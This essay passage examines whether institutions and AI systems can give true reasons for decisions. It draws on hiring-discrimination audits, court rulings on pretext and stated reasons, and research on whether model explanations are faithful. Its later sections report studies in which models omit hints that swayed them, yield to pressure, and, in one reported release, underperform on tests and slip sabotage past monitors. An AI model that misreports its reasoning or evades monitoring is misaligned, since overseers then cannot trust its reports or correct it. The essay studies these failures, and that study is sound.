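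With 108 companies, a few will show a gap by chance, so the researchers had to allow for luck when picking out individual companies. For each company, they calculated the probability of so large a gap if it treated both sets of names alike. They then ranked the companies from the lowest probability to the highest, and the twenty-third had a probability of 2.57%. From the results as a whole, they estimated that at most 39% of the companies, about 42, treated the names alike. About 1.1 of those 42 (42 × 0.0257) would be expected to make the top 23 by luck, which is just under 5% of the list. On the same estimate, at least 61% of the companies discriminated against Black applicants to some degree, though with a more cautious method the figure could be as low as 40%.

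No other team seems to have repeated the experiment with the same companies, so the best check on it comes from its own five rounds. The gaps varied across companies by nearly the same amount when the researchers compared different rounds, or different states, as when they pooled all the data. They also used the first three rounds to predict each company's gap in the last two, and the correlation between the predictions and the estimated true gaps was 0.7. The gap therefore looks like a lasting feature of the company, and one would want evidence of that before calling race the company's reason rather than the reason of a few managers. The study cannot show which policy or habit produced the gap, or whether anyone at the company knew.

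In the study, companies that made their callbacks from a few telephone numbers, a sign that one office handled recruitment, had much smaller gaps than companies where each branch rang applicants itself. This was the strongest predictor of a small gap among the characteristics the researchers examined. They suggest that rules may replace the judgment of individual employees in such companies, which would fit what Braun and her colleagues found. This is only a correlation, and centralized companies may differ in other ways.

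The software that companies use to receive applications explained little of the difference between them. The article puts its share at 0.1%, but this seems to come from a misplaced decimal point. The calculation compares the spread across software providers, 0.006, with a spread across companies of 0.185, but the article's own table gives the latter as 0.0185. The corrected share is about 10%, a hundred times the published figure but still small enough that the researchers' conclusion holds.

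A follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), gave each of 97 of the employers one of four grades for racial bias. The grades were set so that a randomly chosen pair of companies had at most a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, and they explained nearly half of the variation in the racial gap. So outsiders with no access to a company's files or staff can learn something about its reasons that its own personnel department may not know.

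### Which questions an institution can answer

Human institutions can reliably give true reasons for decisions that follow a rule, so the third step of the argument, that no human institution reliably gives true reasons, is wrong about those decisions. If a tax office refuses a woman an allowance because her income is above the limit, that is the true reason, and anyone can check it by asking how the office treats people just below the limit.

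It is also wrong, or at least too strong, about patterns over many decisions. A large employer that wanted to know whether names affect its recruitment could send itself applications as the researchers did. If it has never done so, its ignorance is partly a choice, perhaps a deliberate one, because the results could help a rejected applicant to sue. Smaller employers, such as a bakery that hires three people a year, have a better excuse because they make too few decisions to learn their reasons from statistics. The researchers sent each company about 770 applications on average, and for the 23 they identified, the standard error of the estimated gap still ran from 1.4 to 2.5 points, about the size of the average gap.

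The step holds up best for a single decision that somebody made by judgment, which is where the applicant most wants an answer. Suppose the insurance firm runs the whole experiment on itself and finds a gap of two percentage points against a certain accent. It knows that about two in every hundred applicants with that accent lost an interview because of it, but not whether the man turned down in March was one of them. It could send the manager the same file again with a different recording, but she may remember the first one or have changed since. This obstacle is specific to human deciders, because an engineer can give the same case twice to a program that keeps no memory of it.

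So the second step describes only the usual way institutions find their reasons. The third step holds only as a narrower claim, that a human institution can seldom give someone affected by a single discretionary decision a true and complete reason for it. Even then, the institution can often say which criteria it set beforehand, what information it withheld from the decision-maker, and how she treated similar people.

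## What do courts require of an institution's stated reasons?

The fourth step of the argument is that people accept human institutions even though they can seldom give a true reason for a single discretionary decision. Lawsuits are good evidence of what that acceptance includes, because someone has objected to a decision and a judge must rule on whether the institution's explanation is adequate. American judges have reviewed government agencies' explanations on much the same principles since the 1940s. They usually accept less than a true reason, but they reject some explanations.

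Many decisions need no explanation. Juries return verdicts without reasons, and in most of the United States a private employer may reject an applicant without saying why. The insurance manager would have to defend "too little experience" only if the applicant sued. Government agencies face stricter rules because legislatures give them their powers for particular purposes.

### Judged on the reasons it gave

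An agency cannot defend a decision in court with reasons it thought of later. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's officers and directors bought preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission conceded that the buyers had acted openly and paid a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

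The Court answered that judges had never imposed such a duty on directors merely for being directors. By then the Commission's lawyers had a better argument, which was that managers control the timing of a reorganization and the Commission knew from long experience how they could exploit that. The Court agreed that Congress had given the Commission the power to act on such a ground. But the Commission had not done so, and the Court could uphold its order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

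The Court wanted to keep judges from making policy choices that Congress had left to the agency. It does not hold every institution to its stated reasons. When a lower court reaches the right result for a bad reason, a higher court affirms the result. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the Court also regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

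The rule can even make a court ignore a true reason. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented with two colleagues, thought it obvious that the Commission's members had drawn on their years of experience and had cited the old cases only for support. If he was right, experience was a true reason for the decision, and the Court disregarded it because nobody had written it down. Black complained that the Court was merely making the Commission "use more words". Later events largely supported him. Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote the opinion upholding the Commission's new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). He said the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result".

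The new order does not show whether the Commission was finally stating its true reason or had found a better argument for a result it already wanted, and the Court did not try to find out. The Court had made the Commission take responsibility for a policy, which the directors could then challenge as a policy.

### Questioning the person who decided

American courts usually refuse to let litigants question officials under oath to find the true reasons for a decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about whom he had consulted and how he had studied a record thousands of pages long. The lawyers emphasized a memorandum favourable to their clients that he had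 disregarded.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary should never have had to answer questions about how he reached his decision. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached his judgment, and the Court thought an official deciding a similar kind of case deserved the same respect. Its argument was about independence, and it did not discuss whether officials can know their reasons. The experiments suggest that the rule keeps less useful evidence from courts than it seems to. The people who chose between a hundred pairs of homes could say fairly accurately what had mattered to them, so the Secretary could probably have named his main considerations. But those were largely in his written findings already, and he could only have guessed at anything he had not noticed at the time.

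The rule has an exception for officials whom a court has good grounds to distrust, which the Court explained in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Congress had forbidden him to fund such a road if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and he never explained why he thought there was none. When local people sued, the government defended his choice with sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them.

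The Supreme Court called these statements "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for the trial judge to review the whole file the Secretary had when he decided. If the file did not explain the decision, the judge could call the officials to testify or accept new written findings, though he had to view such findings critically because they too would be written after the event. Findings recorded at the time of a decision protect officials as well as the public, since nobody may then question the officials about their thinking without "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

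On the merits, the judge had to ask whether the Secretary "could have reasonably believed" that there was no good alternative, which depends on whether a justifying reason was available to him. The judge also had to check that the Secretary had considered the relevant factors. This is closer to a question about what caused the decision, although an official can consider a factor without it affecting the decision.

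The true reason for approving the route would have been hard to find anyway. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that no single Secretary had made the decision. One federal office approved the route in 1956 and another in 1966, one Secretary endorsed it in 1968, and his successor gave final approval in 1969. Even an official who knew his own reasons perfectly could have explained only his part of the decision. The objectors also suspected that the Secretary had simply followed the Memphis city council.

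### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted the question would discourage many immigrants from responding and leave about 6.5 million people uncounted, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. States and campaign groups sued.

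In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted from the government's own papers that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and his staff had begun exploring a citizenship question for the census soon after he took office in 2017. They tried to get other agencies to request it and eventually persuaded the Department of Justice to do so. The request can therefore hardly have been a true reason for adding the question. Ross wanted it before anyone had asked him for it, and if Justice had refused, his staff would probably have kept looking for another department to ask.

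By five votes to four, the Court rejected the government's explanation for the citizenship question, though it decided almost everything else in the government's favour. It held that the Constitution allowed the question and that the evidence was good enough to support a decision to ask it. *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (LexisNexis, 2019) reprints the passage in which the Court said that the only reason Ross had stated "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", as Courthouse News reported. The case went back to the department, and the government then gave up the question for 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this had probably made the remaining lawsuits pointless.

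The ruling is narrow. The Court said that officials may have unstated reasons, including political ones, as well as stated ones, and that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because there were others. Ross lost because the only reason he gave was a sham. His decision would probably have been much harder to overturn if he had also given a reason he really held. The majority did not say what his true reason was. Justice Samuel Alito thought that even this ruling went too far, and wrote that courts have no business asking whether an official's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

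### The duty to give reasons in European law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, explained in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998) that the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to understand it and for judges to review it, and that whether the reasons are correct is a separate question. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the court held that a person must normally receive the reasons along with the decision, and that an institution cannot make up for their absence by supplying them in court.

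European judges treat pretext as "misuse of powers". In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice defined this as adopting a measure solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one stated, and required objective and consistent evidence of it. In Europe too, then, an institution with mixed motives will probably survive such a challenge if the unstated purpose was not the main one.

### How a sincere mistake passes

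Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have similar requirements for stated reasons. A reason must date from the time of the decision, be adequate in law and on the evidence, and not be a pretext. An official can give a reason that meets all of these requirements and still be wrong about why she made the decision.

Suppose a federal official denies a farmer a grant because he was rude to her at a meeting, and would have approved it otherwise. His file also shows a weak business plan, which the rules allow her to count against him.

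| What the official did | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|
| Wrote that the farmer was rude | The refusal falls, because the rules do not allow that ground |
| Wrote "weak business plan" and believed it | The refusal stands |
| Wrote "weak business plan", knowing that it was not the reason | The refusal stands unless documents expose her |
| Wrote nothing, and a lawyer later pointed to the business plan | The lawyer's explanation does not count, and the official may have to decide again |

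Officials who tell the truth about their reasons do worst in court. Those who confabulate are safer than those who lie, because nobody can make a strong showing of bad faith against someone who believes her own explanation.

Judges have reasons not to inquire further. If the plan really was weak, a fair-minded official might have refused the grant too. Judges would also have little evidence for reconstructing every official's thinking. Still, the farmer would have received his grant if he had been polite.

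### Where courts do ask about causes

Discrimination law, by contrast, normally uses a counterfactual test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that "because of" normally calls for changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The man whom the insurance manager turned down for his regional accent would probably have no claim under Title VII, which does not mention regions. If the accent marked him as Nigerian, a court would have to ask whether he would have got the job without it.

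Congress also dealt with cases in which either of two causes would have been enough. Since 1991, a worker can win by proving that race or another protected trait was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision without that motive still loses, but it does not have to pay damages or give the worker the job. So if the manager disliked the Nigerian accent and also applied a strict experience rule that the applicant failed, the firm would have broken the law but would not have to hire the applicant.

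It is difficult to prove why an employer made a decision, and for half a century judges have relied on a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then took part in a protest in which drivers blocked roads to its plant. When he applied for work again, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Supreme Court held that he must have a chance to show that this reason was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had employed white workers who had done comparable things.

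*Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a three-step procedure. First, the worker presents enough evidence to raise a suspicion of discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. Finally, the worker must show that this reason is a pretext.

Even in employment discrimination cases, a false reason is not unlawful in itself. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved both reasons an employer gave for dismissing a Black supervisor, but was not convinced that race was the cause and thought personal dislike might have been. The Supreme Court held that the employer could still win.

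Judges disagree about whether an employer can lose when it sincerely believes its stated reason. Many appeals courts hold that a reason the employer honestly believed is not a pretext, however foolish or mistaken it was. Under that rule, the insurance manager wins if the judge believes her. But in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a case about a Black employee who lost her job after poor appraisals, a federal appeals court held that Title VII also covers decisions that result from unthinking stereotypes. The manager could then lose without having lied, and the best evidence against her would be the other man she hired that week, who had just as little experience.

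Comparisons of that kind decided two appeals in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Reaffirms Holistic Review of Discrimination Claims at Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two Black construction workers who complained about their treatment and lost their jobs about a month later for refusing a drug test. A white colleague who refused the same test also lost his job, but the company paid him for the full shift and later rehired him. It then replaced the two Black workers with white ones, one of whom it had previously dismissed for failing a drug test. The appeals court ruled that a jury could infer discrimination from the evidence as a whole.

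The company won the other case. It runs a chain of car-repair shops, grants franchises only to Christians, and turned down an applicant who was Jewish by both ancestry and religion. He sued under a law that forbids racial discrimination but does not cover religion, so he had to show that his ancestry was the cause. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote that any evidence that the policy was a façade for ethnic discrimination would have sent the case to a jury, but he found none. At least two of the chain's more than 250 franchisees were Christians of Jewish ancestry. Comparing them with the applicant is a rough counterfactual test that holds ancestry fixed and changes religion, although two people are a small sample.

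The *McDonnell Douglas* procedure is under attack. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) calls it the most significant and pervasive judicial addition to Title VII. In June 2025 Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that it has no basis in the statute's text and that lower courts are free not to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* reports that he particularly objected to the last step, which requires workers to show that the employer's reason was not the true one. In his view, this demands more than the statute does.

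That objection is sound if a decision can have several causes. The manager's worry about experience and her dislike of the accent may both have been true reasons. If the applicant has to prove that the worry about experience was false, the firm can win by giving a true but incomplete explanation.

Some appeals courts have since relaxed the last step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*. Others feel bound by their precedents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in the South applied the procedure, although two of its judges called it wrong "in more ways than one". The Supreme Court refused to reconsider the procedure on 5 October 2026, and again two weeks later in the case of a Black career counsellor (Elletson, 2026, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). Judges still usually use it to decide whether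 a case should reach a jury.

Employers adapt to these rules. Mondaq's *After Ames* advises them to choose the criteria before the interviews and write down specific reasons when they make the decision, since calling someone "a better fit" explains almost nothing. Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment with police chiefs suggested that choosing criteria in advance makes the stated reasons more likely to be true. Writing with a future lawsuit in mind may have the opposite effect, because the manager will look for the reason that is easiest to defend.

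### Decisions made by software

European law requires something closer to a true reason when software makes the decision. In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the credit-rating company had told her very little.

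The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might be able to comply by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that says "with two fewer missed payments you would have passed" is reporting the result of a counterfactual test. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

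No court in the cases above required that much of a human official. Philosophers dispute whether it is fair to expect more of software than of people, but the difference has a practical basis, since a company can run a credit program again with one entry changed. The right covers only people about whom a machine has made a significant decision without real human involvement. A job applicant at the Stockholm café could probably rely on it if Mona alone had turned her down, but it would not help the café's owners find out why Mona ordered the eggs.

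Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act reaches further in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. It covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring and managing staff. A person seriously affected by such a decision may demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". The Article does not specify whether those elements must be causes, and a court could read it as requiring only an adequate statement.

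The right in Article 86 was due to start on 2 August 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules. In practice, people will probably be unable to use the right before December 2027.

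### A reason commits the person who gives it

Courts value stated reasons even though they are often incomplete or mistaken. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer offered an explanation in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is always more general than the decision it supports. "We turned him down because he had two years' experience" makes sense only if two years' experience counts against other applicants too. Anyone who gives that reason therefore commits herself, at least provisionally, to treating the next such applicant the same way. She can treat that applicant differently, but she must then explain why the cases differ.

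Justice Black had made a similar point in his dissent in *Chenery*, where he called the Commission's ruling in a single case "a general advertisement to the trade". Managers of other holding companies could read it and know not to buy shares during a reorganization. For that purpose, it did not matter whether old court cases or the Commission's own experience had led to the ruling.

Schauer's account also explains why some institutions prefer not to give reasons. An official who gives a reason in effect makes a small rule for future cases, and she may later regret it. The Supreme Court usually gives no reasons when it refuses to hear cases, such as those on *McDonnell Douglas*, and so avoids committing itself to a rule.

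Giving a reason commits a person to it just as firmly when she is wrong about why she decided. The insurance manager may not know that the accent affected her judgment, but once she has written "too little experience", anyone can check that reason against her other hires. When it turns out that she hired a man with the same experience that week, she has to withdraw the reason, reconsider the decision, or point to a relevant difference between the two men.

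She can often find a difference, because her criteria can shift to suit the candidate. But each answer is a new commitment, and the firm can catch an inconsistency only if it keeps her earlier answers and someone compares them.

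## Do AI systems report their own reasons more accurately than people do?

The argument against asking AI-run organizations for true reasons rests on how badly people report their own. That argument would be much weaker if AI systems could report theirs more accurately. Suppose an owner wants to know why Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The logs may hold a chain of thought for that order, which is text that many AI models write to work through a problem before they answer. The owner can also ask Mona, which will write an explanation.

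A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output, and neither a model's chain of thought nor an explanation it gives afterwards is sure to do that. The chain of thought comes before the decision and usually feeds into it, but it leaves out the billions of calculations the model performs for each word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models develop their own methods in training and that their developers do not understand most of them. An explanation that Mona gives afterwards is a new piece of writing, which may draw on what the model has learned about why people order eggs.

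Since researchers can rarely follow a model's calculations, they mostly rely on counterfactual tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a question about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

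Anthropic's researchers have sometimes managed to look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given question, they mapped which features influenced which, then suppressed some of them in the real model to see whether its answer changed as the map predicted.

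The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other found the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The same feature was active in a different task, completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding.

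Nisbett and Wilson would have expected a person to give the same kind of explanation as the model did, a plausible account of how people add. A person who had used pencil and paper would have done better because she would remember carrying the 1, but she could not explain how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15 any better than the model could.

In another case, the model's stated reason was true. The researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model before it answered. When they suppressed those features, the model preferred to ask about appetite instead, a question that fits a gallbladder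 problem.

Two cases are too few to show which kind is more common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. An owner could not yet routinely use this method to check Mona's orders.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. The best-known later study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave two models multiple-choice questions and planted one of six kinds of hint, such as a tag that supposedly showed the answer key. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the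 time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes this design and extends it.

Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an owner can't treat length as a sign of candour. Chen's team also studied training that led models to exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young asked each of twelve open-weight models 498 questions, with and without each hint, and collected 41,832 answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not clearly better.

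These rates depend heavily on the method. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen's team found. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% on a similar test. Young's hints were more explicit, and his judge may have accepted vaguer acknowledgments. When he classified the same chains of thought another way, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found that an ordinary DeepSeek model, without the training that makes R1 reason at length, described the hint's influence only 7% of the time.

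| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than they acknowledged an expert's opinion or their own supposed past. Luna recommended dismissing a worker because the lab had asked whether the worker was really the right fit. That question was closer to an expert's opinion than to a stolen answer key, so an owner should expect an agent to leave that kind of influence out of its explanations more often.

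Young also compared how often the reasoning and the final answers mentioned the hint, using a cruder keyword search. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation for many cases is that a model asked to pick one of four options may just name the option.

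### Asking for the influence directly

That explanation is less convincing when somebody asks the model to say what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models 1,708 quiz questions with a user's hesitant suggestion attached, and told them to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer at most once without it. They counted it as making no difference if the model had not followed it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

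| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it made no difference | Accuracy (0.50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

The last column averages how often the model rightly credited the suggestion and how often it rightly left it out. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models, at (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited influential suggestions most often, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference nearly as often, much as the readers of Updike's story credited passages that had not moved them. Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases.

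The suggestions seldom swayed these models, however. Wrong suggestions changed between 3% and 12% of their answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and fewer of their answers to ordinary trivia. At these rates, a hidden suggestion would usually not have changed any single decision an owner asked about, but a firm that made thousands of decisions a day would have many that were changed.

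Zhou and colleagues also trained four small models, using the repeated questions to work out the correct report in each case. Their accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to admit the influence in its chain of thought did not help, since it scored 0.74 there but 0.50, which is chance, in the line the user reads. Training a model only on users' suggestions made its reports about other kinds of information less accurate.

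### The weights task for models

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with people. Its team included Adam Morris, who led the study in which people chose between a hundred pairs of homes. The researchers had two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, make choices on behalf of a hundred characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat and Thor buying a refrigerator. They drew five preference weights at random for each character, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on fifty of each character's choices but never showed them the weights.

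After training, the models chose much as the characters would have. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with those estimated from the models' own choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 respectively, so common sense about flats and refrigerators cannot explain the result.

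The researchers then gave the models the correct weights for half the characters as examples of accurate reporting and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the 0.80 that people reached on one set of homes, and conclude that trained models do about as well. People's averages ran from 0.57 to 0.86 across homes and films, so the trained models fall within the human range. But the people had no training in reporting weights, so the fair comparison is with an untrained model, which scored 0.40 to 0.54. The methods also differed. The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure pools hundreds of weights from all the characters. People could also draw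 on their memory of a hundred recent choices, but the models could not see theirs when they answered.

The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Training a preference into a model may also have trained it to describe that preference. An owner who only needs an accurate report can ignore whether it came from introspection or training, as she could with a human manager.

There is also evidence that the ordinary explanations models give carry real information about how the models decide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted what another model would do, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, leaving most of them wrong.

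### Swapped choices and missing facts

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice-blindness test on people and models. Fifty people picked the better of two AI-written replies. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu then had fifteen models make such choices and give reasons, and thanked them for preferring the reply they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

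The models had an advantage because their first answer and its reasons were still in the conversation, while the people could not look back. When Wu had the models first answer with a letter and no reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every swap either way. Wu describes much of this success as matching text rather than self-monitoring, which seems right, but an owner who keeps the text would still benefit from it.

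Pressure changed the models' answers far more often than trickery did. When Wu correctly reminded a model of its choice and then pressed it to change its mind, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. An owner who asks, "Surely you ordered the eggs because they were cheap?" may just get the model's agreement.

Sometimes a model has no earlier decision to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which two models played a game that required a secret choice. The models had not made a choice unless it was written in text they could read. Otherwise, they chose only when they had to reveal their choice, and then gave explanations that fitted it. When the experimenters wrote down both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models gave that reason.

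The insurance manager's "too little experience" is a claim that something was missing. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested claims of this kind. Small models used short profiles of several films to answer questions such as which film's director died later. One model ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

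Over many such questions the results were mixed. In one group of three models, there were about 3.6 cases where only the missing fact changed the choice for every case where only the irrelevant sentence did, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 8.3. A second group of models showed no clear effect, and neither did the first group when it had six options instead of four. An irrelevant sentence also changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had rejected than to one it had not mentioned. A switch is therefore weak evidence that the missing fact was the reason. About 32% of the specific objections were false, and anyone with the file could have caught them, because the profile contained what the model said was missing.

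### A chain of thought that the model can control

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's "monitorability" had decreased, meaning that its chain of thought is less useful for spotting misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

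OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to hide what it was doing, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI has also found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. The results still make the chain of thought weaker evidence, because a model that can choose what to put there may write it with its readers in mind, as a manager might write her notes with a future lawsuit in mind.

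Astra's design also raised concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

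### Many agents and their summaries

In an AI-run organization, many agents would take part in a decision. Their messages to one another are text, so the organization can keep all of them, whereas no human firm has a transcript of its managers' informal conversations. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of what its most capable models do inside the company, including their chains of thought.

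Reading such records takes time. Three investigators working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the behaviour of a large group of its agents for a report published in August 2026 (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, puts the group at about 1,200. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log serious incidents systematically and have investigators look for the "motives" behind them.

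Few principals could do that for ordinary decisions, so they would depend on summaries. Suppose a supplier's suggestion influences a purchasing agent, which reports to a second agent, which reports to a third, which reports to the owner. If each agent passes on the suggestion 55% of the time, GPT-5.5's rate in the quiz experiment, the owner will hear of it in about 17% of cases (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55). At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, she would hear of it in about 0.5% of cases. Real agents may do better, because summarizing a purchase is different from answering a quiz, but the loss grows with each additional report.

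Zhou and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether agents report relying on other agents. They gave small models a question together with another AI's answer. When that answer influenced the response, one model credited it 16% of the time. A larger model from the same developer credited it 91% of the time, but also did so in 28% of the cases where the answer had made no difference.

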